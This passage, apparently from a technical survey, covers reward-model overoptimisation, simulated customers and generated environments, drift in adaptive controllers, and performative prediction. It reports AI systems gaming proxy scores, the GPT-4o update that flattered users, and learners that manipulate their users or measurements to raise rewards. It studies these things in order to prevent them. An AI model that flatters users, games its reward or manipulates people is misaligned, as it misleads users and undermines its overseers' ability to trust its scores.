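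Average loss is the wrong measure of safety for systems that cannot tolerate even one bad trial. The formula for Alibaba's safety zone shows why its approach does not work for such systems. If a robot on a staircase would lose 1,000 points by falling, and moving its foot by one centimetre can make the difference between a step and a fall, then L_Q is at least 1,000 per centimetre. With a tolerated loss of 5 points and one step of exploration, the robot may deviate by at most a twentieth of a millimetre, which is too little to learn much from.

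Designers of such systems can let a person intervene, as RECAP does, but this only helps if the person can react in time. They can also test each candidate in a simulator before using it, as in Prothmann's traffic lights, which prevents the failures that the simulator can reproduce. For failures it can't reproduce, they have to rely on real trials under less dangerous conditions, such as a robot in a harness on a low step. These trials provide real outcomes, but the low step is still a stand-in for the staircase where the robot will work.

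## Language models trained on simulated judges, users and environments

A language model is a policy too. It observes the text so far and chooses what to write next, and developers train it on a score much as roboticists train a gait. People cannot judge millions of practice replies, and few companies would let a half-trained program loose on their customers or their software. Developers therefore use stand-ins:

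| Stand-in | What it replaces | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, a neural network that scores replies | Human judgement | How good a reply is |
| Simulated user, a second language model that plays a customer | A real customer | What the customer does next, and how satisfied the customer is |
| Generated environment, a language model that predicts what a website or program will show next | Real software | What an action does, and whether the task succeeded |

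Simulated users and generated environments resemble a robot's simulator because they predict consequences, whereas a reward model can be wrong only about value. When a language model writes a single reply, each new word is added to the text, so no simulator is needed to predict the next state. Training on a reward model in this setting is like the case of the cleaning robot with an accurate model of the world but the wrong reward. Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse still apply, but the bounds on errors that build up from step to step do not.

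### The rise and fall of the true score

To build a reward model, developers show people two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. A neural network then learns to give each reply a score R, so that the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))). If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted probability is 73%. The developers then train the language model to write replies with high scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the simplest form of RLHF, people give their feedback before this training starts, on replies from an earlier version of the model, so the learning loop is open.

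Measuring how true quality changes during such training would take a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of human judges. This "gold" judge labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold judge.

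They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling has the model write n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In both cases they measured how far the new policy had moved from the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability of what the new policy writes. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score R followed

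R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly it wears off. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score keeps rising throughout.

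Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n from results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Their curves also show a working policy getting better and then worse as optimisation against one fixed proxy continues, which the robot studies did not show.

Larger reward models and more labels made the decline milder. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from training because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of language model, and they warn that the trends may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the score.

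Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to the extremal case of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers were always better in the labelled data, the reward model will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Noise that is equally large for every reply cannot explain the decline, because it only makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, as in the example of the thousand gaits.

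The experiment's main weakness is that its gold judge is a neural network of the same type as the proxies. They may share errors, in which case real people would start to disagree with the proxy sooner than the gold judge did. The experiment also does not account for the possibility that people's labels fail to reflect what they want.

Some later methods train the language model directly on the human comparisons, without a separate reward model, but the problem remains. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. It again used a model to measure true quality, in this case GPT-4, which compared the replies with human answers. Correcting the training objective for length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

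### Heavy-tailed errors

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The language model maximises

(average proxy score) − λ · (KL divergence from the starting model),

where λ is a weight that the developers choose. In Gao and colleagues' experiments the penalty worked like early stopping. It made training settle at a shorter distance, but the gold score at any given distance was no better than without it. (They add that this result may depend on the training settings.)

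Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether such a penalty can be relied on depends on the tail of the reward model's error distribution. The tail is heavy if large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, and light otherwise.

Suppose that the starting model occasionally writes a reply that the reward model overrates by t points. Training can add about one point to the average score by making that reply a share 1/t of everything the model writes. If the reply originally had probability p, the cost in KL divergence is roughly (1/t) · ln(1/(tp)). The table gives the exact cost when p is 1/t², which is a heavy tail, and when p is e^(−t), which is a light one:

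| Overrated by | New share of replies | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 in 10 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 100 points | 1 in 100 | 0.036 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 points | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0008 | 1.0 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score while its KL divergence from the starting model stays arbitrarily small. No weight λ on the divergence penalty is then large enough to offset the gain in score. Nearly all the policy's replies are the same as before. If true quality is light-tailed, it ends up no higher than where it started, even though the score rises enormously. When the errors are light-tailed, a small divergence allows only a small gain in score.

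A second, more encouraging theorem shows that true quality grows without bound as developers relax the penalty, provided that the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and that true quality is itself light-tailed and has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues' gold scores did not behave like that, probably because the errors were not independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this assumption is violated in practice. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes its largest errors on those answers, and light-tailed errors do not help if the long answers are also bad.

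Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applies. The scores of 30,000 random strings and of 16,000 texts from a language model looked mostly light-tailed, though one of the plots was ambiguous. They also searched for the highest-scoring text, and the best they found scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3. The language model was so unlikely to write this text that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so it cannot rule out rarer and larger errors.

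The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad solutions exist, but ordinary training may never find them. Developers can also exclude them by capping the score, though this is a drawback where extreme outcomes matter. For example, a share-trading program with a capped reward is penalised no more for an enormous loss than for a very large one.

### New labels for the current model

A more direct remedy is to have people compare replies from the current model, retrain the reward model on those comparisons, and then continue training the language model. This is like refitting a simulator to runs of the latest policy, except that the new data correct the estimate of what people prefer rather than the simulated physics.

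Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with new labels before each, and that α and β stay the same. Each round adds (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), so the total is

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Using k rounds of relabelling therefore adds βd ln k to the gold score. At the distance where the gold score from a single round would peak, two rounds would give 1.7 times that score and four rounds 2.4 times. Gao and colleagues say that the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds, because the gain cannot grow for ever.

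Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model. A 7-billion-parameter gold judge again replaced people in labelling pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions per round. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, the score stayed positive even at large KL divergences. Over-optimisation shrank but never disappeared, and for most versions of the method the improvement levelled off after three rounds.

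The results depended on what the method carried over from one round to the next. Training the reward model on all the labels so far worked best. Training it on only the newest labels also gave much better results than the first round, even though it had no more data than before, so the improvement comes partly from which replies were labelled. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds had no clear advantage over using the latest one, except with larger reward models.

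Restarting the language model from its original version in every round was the most reliable choice. A model carried over from the previous round kept the behaviour it had learned from the old reward model. After it over-optimised again in the second round, its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth, even with a better reward model. Physical Intelligence also restarts its robots' training from the original network in each round, for a similar reason.

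Both studies of relabelling assume the judge is right. When real people do the labelling, new labels correct the reward model only as far as those people can tell a good reply from one that merely looks good. Training on users' ratings can also teach a model to flatter them (see "How a controller that learns from outcomes can still drift").

### A drift controller that sees no outcomes

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to catch over-optimisation during training without new labels. The method replaces the single score with a preference model that compares two replies on three learned components. The components have no fixed meaning, but the paper describes them as roughly helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness.

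For each prompt, the language model writes eight replies. The method compares each reply with the other seven on each of three components, rescales the three sets of results to the same spread, and adds them up. As a result, a reply that scores far above the rest on one component but below them on the other two components gains little.

A controller also monitors how the variation between replies is distributed over the components. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the components' shares of the total variance now, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ their shares at the start. The drift is

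D = a₁ ln(a₁/b₁) + a₂ ln(a₂/b₂) + a₃ ln(a₃/b₃).

If D exceeds 0.2, the controller multiplies each component's weight by the square root of b/a, rescales the weights so that they average 1, and raises the penalty on distance from the starting model by half. It repeats this at every step until D has fallen, then gradually relaxes. Suppose three components start with equal shares, and the first grows to 70% while the other two shrink to 15% each. D is then 0.28, and the first adjustment lowers the first component's weight to 0.56 and raises the other two to 1.22.

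Umer and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion parameters for five epochs (passes through the prompts), with and without the controller. The figures, corrected for reply length, are the percentages of prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo, acting as the judge, preferred the model's reply to its own.

| Preference model | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
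| 2 billion parameters | Off | 45.4 | 48.6 | 47.1 | 43.9 | 39.3 |
| 2 billion parameters | On | 45.6 | 48.9 | 51.1 | 50.8 | 50.2 |
| 8 billion parameters | Off | 49.7 | 55.9 | 52.8 | 51.5 | 47.8 |
| 8 billion parameters | On | 49.8 | 54.0 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

Without the controller, the win rate followed the usual pattern of rising and then falling, but with it the win rate levelled off near its peak. After five epochs, the difference was 10.9 points with the smaller preference model and 8.7 with the larger one.

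The controller's benefit is much smaller when compared with stopping training at the right time. With the larger preference model, the best result was 56.8 with the controller and 55.9 without it. With the smaller preference model, it was 51.1 with the controller and 48.6 without it. The controller mostly saves developers from having to find the best time to stop, which would require scores from outside the training process.

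Some of the numbers do not fit the explanation well. With the larger preference model and no controller, drift was only 0.11 at the end of the third epoch, below the threshold of 0.2, yet the runs with and without the controller already differed by 3.7 points. In the second epoch, the run without the controller was 2 points ahead. Drift may have temporarily exceeded the threshold between measurements, or scores may vary by a few points between runs. The table gives one result per setting, with no spread over repeated runs.

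Umer and colleagues' monitor is "closed-loop", as they call it, in the control engineer's sense, but the learning loop is still open. All three shares come from a preference model that stays fixed throughout training, and none depends on whether a reply helped anybody. The controller cannot detect a fault for which the preference model has no component, a limit that Umer and colleagues acknowledge. It also cannot distinguish exploitation from legitimate learning that happens to favour one component. With a threshold of 0.05, it intervened so early that the win rate after three epochs was 52.4, slightly below the 52.8 without any controller. Like the uncertainty penalties in "Limiting the damage without real outcomes", the shares can serve as a warning sign, but developers need other evidence to calibrate them.

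### Simulated customers

Training a program to deal with customers requires someone or something to play the customer. In τ-bench, a common test, a language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return an order, while another model, the agent, looks up records and carries out the request. An automatic check then compares the final database with the correct one. Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customer with people and left the agent unchanged.

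In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on τ-bench's 165 tasks. They combined measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into an index of similarity to people, from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Simulated customers were too polite and too uniform, and supplied all their details at once. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of complaining. This created an "easy mode" in which agents succeeded more often than they did with people.

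The simulators also gave higher ratings than people did. GPT-5.1, for instance, overrated the agent's overall quality by 18% of the scale. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, and four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people or users scored only 47 to 67. The automatic check did not make up for this, because its results were only weakly related to people's ratings of the service.

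Simulated users resemble people more closely when the comparison is limited to the agent's success rate. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty and measured how far the agent's success with simulated users differed from its success with people. The average difference was about 10 percentage points for the closest simulators, compared with 8 between groups of people.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that the choice of simulator also affects an agent's success rate. The same agent completed 67.0% of the retail tasks with one model as the customer and 75.9% with another. The researchers then chose 18 tasks on which success with a simulated user averaged 50%. Success with participants in the United States was close to this, at 45.2%, but the gaps were larger at individual difficulty levels. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks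 where it had never succeeded with the simulated user, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Each task's difficulty level was based on only five simulated runs, so chance accounts for part of these differences.

The simulator's average error was also higher for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points). The agent succeeded less often with the first group (39.4% against 50.6%).

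Both studies paid people to play customers from written instructions, so real customers may differ from the simulators in further ways. The studies show that simulated users are wrong in a consistent direction, which a search can exploit. For example, an agent that practises only with customers who volunteer every detail has no reason to learn to ask for details. Neither study trained an agent, so they don't show how much performance an agent would lose by training on simulated users.

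### Generated software

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, trained agents in a simulated world and tested them outside it. Their system, DreamGym, uses a language model as the environment. When the agent takes an action, such as clicking a button, the model writes out reasoning about the consequences and then a description of the next page. At the end, the model judges whether the agent has completed the task. To keep the model's predictions consistent, DreamGym gives it the history of the attempt and a few similar examples from a store of earlier experience.

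DreamGym also generates new tasks by varying those on which the agent succeeds only some of the time, because the agent learns little from tasks it always passes or always fails.

Chen and colleagues measured success on three benchmarks: WebShop (online shopping), ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home) and WebArena-Lite (work on realistic websites). The figures below are averages over three language models and, for reinforcement learning, two training algorithms:

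| Training | Steps in the benchmark itself | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded attempts | 20,000 | 33% | 67% | 6% |
| Reinforcement learning in the benchmark | 80,000 | 64% | 70% | 6% |
| Reinforcement learning in DreamGym only | 0 | 63% | 64% | 12% |
| DreamGym, then the benchmark | 5,000 | 70% | 71% | 12% |

Agents trained only in DreamGym's generated environment did nearly as well on WebShop as agents trained in the benchmark itself, scored about 6 points lower on ALFWorld, and succeeded roughly twice as often on WebArena-Lite. The WebArena-Lite baseline is weak because the benchmark has no reliable way to reset a website after an attempt, which makes direct training difficult. Success there also remained low. Chen and colleagues give a rate above 30% in their text, but their results table lists 9.1% to 14.5% for these agents.

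DreamGym still needs real data, despite the zero in the third row. Its environment model learned from recordings of earlier attempts at the benchmarks, and 10,000 recorded steps were enough for agents on WebShop to exceed 50%. In this respect DreamGym resembles the robot projects that started from human demonstrations.

The last row adds a short period of learning from actual outcomes. On WebShop, 5,000 steps in the benchmark after practice in DreamGym gave better results than 80,000 steps without that practice. On WebArena-Lite, the steps in the benchmark added almost nothing. All three benchmarks are hand-built copies of shops, homes and websites, so the gains carried over from a generated environment to a hand-built one. Whether they would carry over to software in daily use is untested.

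## How a controller that learns from outcomes can still drift

Learning from real outcomes takes the simulator's errors out of the score, but the score can still be wrong. Measurements are noisy, they may record something other than what the designer wants, and the controller's own actions can change them. Any of these problems can make a controller drift, meaning that it keeps changing and its real performance gets worse while its score stays level or improves.

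### A gain that grows on noise

Control engineers met this problem decades before machine learning researchers did. In adaptive control, a controller adjusts its own settings while it runs. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the early motivation to autopilots for fast aircraft, which fly in such varied conditions that no fixed setting suits them all.

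A very simple adaptive controller pushes against an error e with a strength k·e, where k is the gain. It raises the gain at a rate equal to the squared error:

dk/dt = e².

The controller treats a persistent error as a sign that its push is too weak, so it increases k. If the sensor is perfect, the error shrinks to zero and k stops growing.

Suppose that sensor noise leaves a measured error with a mean square of 0.01, whatever the controller does. The gain then grows by 0.01 per second on average, or 36 per hour. It can never fall, because the squared error is never negative.

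A high gain does no harm in a simple enough model of the machine. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) gives a famous example in which the designers assume that the machine responds like a single slow lag, 2/(s + 1). The real machine also has faster parts, which multiply this by 229/(s² + 30s + 229). The assumed machine is stable at any gain, but the real one begins to oscillate at a gain of about 17. If the gain k starts at zero and grows by 36 per hour, it reaches that level in 28 minutes. The measured error shows little sign of trouble until shortly before then. Once the oscillation starts, the error grows and the rule raises the gain further.

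Rohrs and colleagues analysed more elaborate adaptation rules than this one, and found that a steady oscillating disturbance could drive the gain up without limit in those too. The journal published the paper with a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström and a note that the paper had already caused years of discussion among specialists.

### Leakage and dead zones

Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotović proposed a remedy in the early 1980s that engineers call the σ-modification, or leakage. The controller constantly loses a small share of its gain:

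dk/dt = e² − σk.

With σ = 0.001 per second, noise and leakage balance when 0.001k = 0.01, so the gain settles at 10. Another remedy is a dead zone, in which the controller ignores errors below some threshold. The table shows both remedies applied to the noisy sensor, assuming the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Rule | Effect of the noise on k | Time until k reaches 17 |
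|---|---|---|
| No protection | Grows by 36 per hour | 28 minutes |
| Leakage, σ = 0.001 | Settles at 10 | Never |
| Dead zone, errors below 0.3 ignored | Grows by about 1 per hour | 16 hours |

The dead zone only slows the drift here, because errors drawn from a bell curve occasionally exceed any threshold. If the disturbance has a known upper limit, a dead zone can stop the drift completely. *Estimated optimality and robustness of nonlinear adaptive control systems under bounded disturbances* (2025) states a theorem that all signals stay bounded and the controller reaches its goal, provided that the goal allows more error than the disturbance makes unavoidable. However, the dead zone also stops the controller from learning from small errors that are real. *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) therefore proves only that the error of its controller with a dead zone converges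 to the edge of the zone, not to zero.

Leakage has a less obvious price. In the example, it keeps the gain safe only if the noise stays near the expected level, since noise with twice the mean square would take k to 20. Leakage also removes gain that the machine needs. Karafyllis and Krstic (2024), in *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control*, work this out for a machine whose deviation y from its target grows by itself at a rate θ, which the controller does not know. Their controller has a fixed gain c, an adaptive gain that grows at the rate Γy² and leaks at the rate σ, and an extra push of strength q against large deviations. If θ is larger than c, the machine can come to rest at

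y = ±√(σ(θ − c) / (Γ + σq)).

With their values of θ = 3, c = 1, Γ = 10 and σ = q = 0.5, the offset is 0.31, even without noise or disturbance. At y = 0 the gain would leak away until it was too weak to hold the machine, and the deviation would grow again. The machine therefore settles where the deviation is just large enough to replace the gain that leaks away. The offset depends on θ, which is unknown, so the designer cannot predict its size.

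Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that corrections such as leakage are equivalent to what machine learning calls regularisation, an added penalty on large parameter values. The penalty that keeps a language model near its starting version during training works similarly, but it pulls towards the starting model instead of towards zero, so how much performance it sacrifices depends on how far the best policy is from that model.

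Designers can also set a ceiling for the gain, a method engineers call projection. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) prove that this keeps an adaptive system bounded for a class of neglected dynamics that includes the 1985 example. A ceiling of 15 would work for that machine. But the designer has to know that a gain below 15 is enough to control the machine and that it becomes unstable only at some gain above 15, and adaptive control was supposed to make such knowledge unnecessary.

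Karafyllis, Krstic and Aslanidis (2024), in *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems*, combine several of these ideas. The controller's gain grows only while the deviation exceeds a threshold, and it grows more slowly as it gets larger. They prove that, however large the disturbance, the deviation eventually falls below any level the designer chooses and the gain stays finite. The proof does not require knowing the size of the disturbance or the unknown parameters, but it assumes that the equations have the right structure and that the controller measures the machine's state exactly. A noisy sensor or an unmodelled fast part, both present in the original problem, would violate these assumptions.

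### Quiet periods and sudden bursts

Noise can also do damage when a controller estimates how the machine works and nothing much is happening. Suppose a process follows the rule

next y = a·y + b·u,

where u is the controller's action, a is 0.5 and b is 1. The target is y = 1, which requires u = 0.5. As long as the process sits at its target, the data show only that a + 0.5b = 1. Many pairs of estimates satisfy this equation, and noise can move the controller from one pair to another without making its predictions at the target any worse.

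| Estimate of a | Estimate of b | Predicted y at the target | What becomes of a small deviation after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | It disappears |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | Two-thirds as large, on the other side |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | Equally large, on the other side |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.5 times as large, on the other side |

With the estimates in the last row, the next small disturbance starts a growing oscillation. The oscillation makes y and u vary, which supplies the missing information, so the estimates improve and the process settles again. Then the drift can resume. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe this as bursting. The refitted speed machine in "Correcting the simulator from real outcomes" had the same gap in its data, because its runs at a single speed could not separate two unknown numbers.

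Bursting does not occur if the data keep varying enough to determine the estimates, a condition engineers call persistent excitation. Annaswamy and Fradkov summarise a 1986 theorem by Narendra and Annaswamy that guarantees an adaptive system stays bounded if the variation in the signal it has to follow exceeds a fixed multiple of the largest disturbance. Operators therefore have to keep varying a process that is running well, and vary it more when the disturbances are larger.

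Annaswamy and Fradkov think that systems with neural-network controllers are also highly prone to bursting if the machine changes in a way the network's training did not cover and the network keeps learning. They consider the analysis of such systems an open problem.

### Learning to live with a worn machine

A deviation can also be real but have a cause the controller should not adapt to. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, discusses robots that open vials. Their finger pads wear, camera mounts shift and motors heat up, so the same command gradually produces a different movement. The monograph warns that a team that retrains on every deviation may teach the policy to compensate for a deteriorating machine.

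Suppose a joint needs 60% of its motor's full power when new, and the motor loses 2% of its strength each month. A policy that keeps learning will command a little more power every month, and the robot's success rate will not change. After about 25 months the policy commands full power and can no longer compensate. A fixed policy would have performed visibly worse within months, and somebody would have inspected the motor.

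The monograph recommends finding the cause before choosing the correction. A loose camera mount needs repair and recalibration, while repeated failure on a new type of cap that the camera sees correctly may justify more training. To tell these causes apart, the team needs records of what the robot observed, what it planned, what it did, which hardware it had and whether a person intervened. In the example, the power that the policy commanded would have revealed the wear from the start. A team that tracks how far its controller has adapted, as well as how well it performs, can set a limit at which a technician inspects the machine. This diagnostic work takes time and expertise, which automatic retraining was meant to save.

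### When the outcome is a rating

A controller can still drift if its measurements are accurate but record the wrong thing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The company began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

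In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI thinks they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

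A calculation with invented figures shows how an additional reward can have this effect although no judge changes its mind. Suppose the main reward gives a candid reply 8 points and a flattering one 6. Users approve of the candid reply 60% of the time and of the flattering one 85% of the time. If each 10% of approval earns w points, the totals are

candid: 8 + 6w, flattering: 6 + 8.5w.

Training favours the candid reply when w is below 0.8 and flattery when it is above. The ratings can still be useful for other replies, for example where a thumbs-down points to a factual mistake.

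Before release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead, a decision it later called wrong. A trial that measures whether users like a model is poorly suited to detecting flattery, because it relies on the same kind of approval as the reward. OpenAI said that it would in future treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the metrics look good.

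This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. But the case does show that feedback from real users does not by itself prevent over-optimisation. Although the learning loop was closed under the first section's definition, the feedback measured users' approval when they read the response, not whether the advice turned out well weeks later.

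The same temptation arises with machinery when outcomes are slow. If bearings take a year to wear out, engineers may let a controller learn from bearing temperature after an hour, because in past records hot bearings wore out sooner. The controller might then learn to switch the machine off and on, which keeps the bearings cool but wears them more with every start. The correlation in the records was real, but it came from machines that were not being run to keep their bearings cool.

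A fast measure stays useful if someone keeps comparing it with the slow one. The engineers could take a few machines apart every few months and check whether cool bearings are still less worn. They have to use machines run by the current controller, because the correlation in the old records may no longer hold once the controller has learned new behaviour. The time between inspections also limits how fast the controller can safely learn, since one that changes every day can drift a long way before the next inspection.

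### Predictions that change what they predict

A third kind of drift occurs when the controller's decisions change the data it later learns from. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of this in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome.

Consider a lender who charges higher interest to groups with a higher predicted rate of default. Higher interest makes repayment harder, so the prediction partly causes the defaults. Suppose that a prediction p leads to an actual default rate of

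q = 0.05 + 0.5p.

If the lender starts by predicting a 30% default rate, 20% of borrowers default. The lender retrains on this result and predicts 20%, and 15% default. Further rounds give default rates of 12.5% and 11.25%, and the rate approaches 10%, where prediction and outcome agree.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. No other model would do better on the data that arise while this model is in use. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that it would itself produce. Let L(θ, D) be the average loss of model θ on data D, and let D(θ) be the data that arise when θ is in use. Then

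θ is stable if L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(θ′, D(θ)) for every other model θ′,

θ is optimal if L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(θ′, D(θ′)) for every other model θ′.

In the lending example the two differ. If the loss is the squared difference between the prediction p and what each borrower does (1 for default, 0 for repayment), its average is 0.05 + 0.4p. This is 0.09 at the stable point of 10%, and lowest, at 0.05, when the lender predicts that nobody will default. That prediction is wrong, since 5% still do, but the lower interest prevents half of the defaults that occur at the stable point. Retraining never finds this solution, because each round treats the latest data as given.

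Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining approaches a single stable point if the loss is sufficiently well-behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the model. For the lender, this means that raising the prediction by one point must raise actual defaults by less than one point. If it raises them by 1.2 points, a lender who starts by predicting 10% will go on to predict 17%, 25% and 35%, and each retraining makes matters worse even though the data are accurate. They also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the response is weak.

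However, "optimal" here means only that the loss is as low as possible. Suppose the default rate is q = 0.05 + 0.95p, where p is the predicted probability of default. The average loss is then 0.05 + 0.85p − 0.9p², which is lowest when p is 100%. At that prediction, the lender charges so much that every borrower defaults, and the loss is zero because the prediction was correct. A learning process that accounts for its own influence can therefore be more dangerous than one that ignores it, if it is scored on accuracy and the designer cares about the borrowers.

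An internet forum post describes a toy model of a similar loop with hostile users. A service can answer each question quickly or slowly, and its controller learns from past logs which to choose. The figures below are invented to fill in the model. A slow answer carries a penalty equal to losing 5 percentage points of accuracy, and high-stakes questions look just like ordinary ones.

| | Quick answers correct | Slow answers correct |
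|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 98% | 99% |
| High-stakes questions | 50% | 95% |

At first, 1% of questions are high-stakes. In the logs, slow answers score 94.0 after a penalty for slowness and quick ones score 97.5, so the controller switches to quick answers. Attackers notice the weakness and send more high-stakes questions, whose share grows by half each round and reaches 11.4% after six rounds. Wrong answers to high-stakes questions rise from 0.5 per 1,000 questions before the switch to 5 just after it, and to 57 after the six rounds.

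Whether this continues depends on whether the logs record the wrong answers. If they do, slow answers become the better choice once high-stakes questions exceed 9% of the total, and the next retraining corrects the mistake, though late. If nobody reports the wrong answers, the quick policy keeps its high score and the damage keeps growing. The post offers no data from a real service, so its model shows only that such a loop is possible. The post suggests setting aside some real questions for evaluation only, and requiring slow answers wherever a mistake would be serious, regardless of the average score.

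### Users who become easier to please

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ask when a learning system will use its influence on its own data. For instance, a news service can get more clicks by choosing better articles for its readers, or by changing its readers so that they click more. Designers usually want only the first, but Krueger and colleagues found that a small change in the training procedure can determine which they get.

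Suppose a program that shows readers plain headlines gets 10 clicks a day. Using sensational headlines for a day loses one click that day but adds three the next, because readers come back. Training on each day's clicks alone therefore favours plain headlines. But suppose the company also runs several versions of the program and, at the end of each week, replaces the worst with copies of the best. The plain version gets 70 clicks in a week. A version that happens to use sensational headlines gets 9 on the first day and 12 on each of the other six, for a total of 81. The company therefore copies the sensational version, even though every version was trained only on same-day clicks.

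In the paper's tests, which used a similar trade-off between present and later reward, an outer selection process of this kind sometimes produced systems that exploited their influence. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, sometimes did too, even when the researchers set it to count only immediate reward. In a simulated recommendation service, stronger outer selection also improved performance by changing the users.

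The proposed remedy is to swap the programs between groups of users. If each version serves different readers every day, the three extra clicks go to whichever version serves those readers next. The sensational version then gets about 63 clicks in a week, compared with at least 70 for the plain ones, so the incentive disappears. In the paper's tests, the systems that had failed passed once their programs were swapped. The method needs several separate groups, so a power company with only one grid couldn't use it. It also fails if the influence spreads between groups.

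The result also applies when engineers regularly retrain a controller and keep whichever version did best in use. The engineers are then the outer selection process, and they may select for influence even if the training code doesn't reward it.

### The case for leaving outcomes out

These cases suggest a reason to deliberately keep the learning loop open. Training strengthens whatever raises the score. If the score comes from the real world, the ways to raise it include flattering the people who give ratings, making users more predictable and interfering with the sensor that takes the measurement. A search that tries enough variants and keeps the highest-scoring ones will find these methods if they work, even if the system does not plan them.

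If a controller's score comes only from a simulator, nothing that happens to a real user or sensor can raise it, so training doesn't push the controller to influence them. If the controller also stops learning before deployment, the version that passed its tests is still the one in use a year later. Engineers can study the mistakes of a fixed simulator, but a controller that keeps learning may develop new ones after its last inspection. Keeping real measurements out of the score matters more as systems become more capable, because they can find more ways to influence those measurements.

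Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) work out a careful version of this idea in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. It might still manipulate people through its answers, if their reactions affected its reward. One of their two designs, the counterfactual oracle, removes this incentive in four steps:

1. The oracle gives its answer, and nobody reads it yet.
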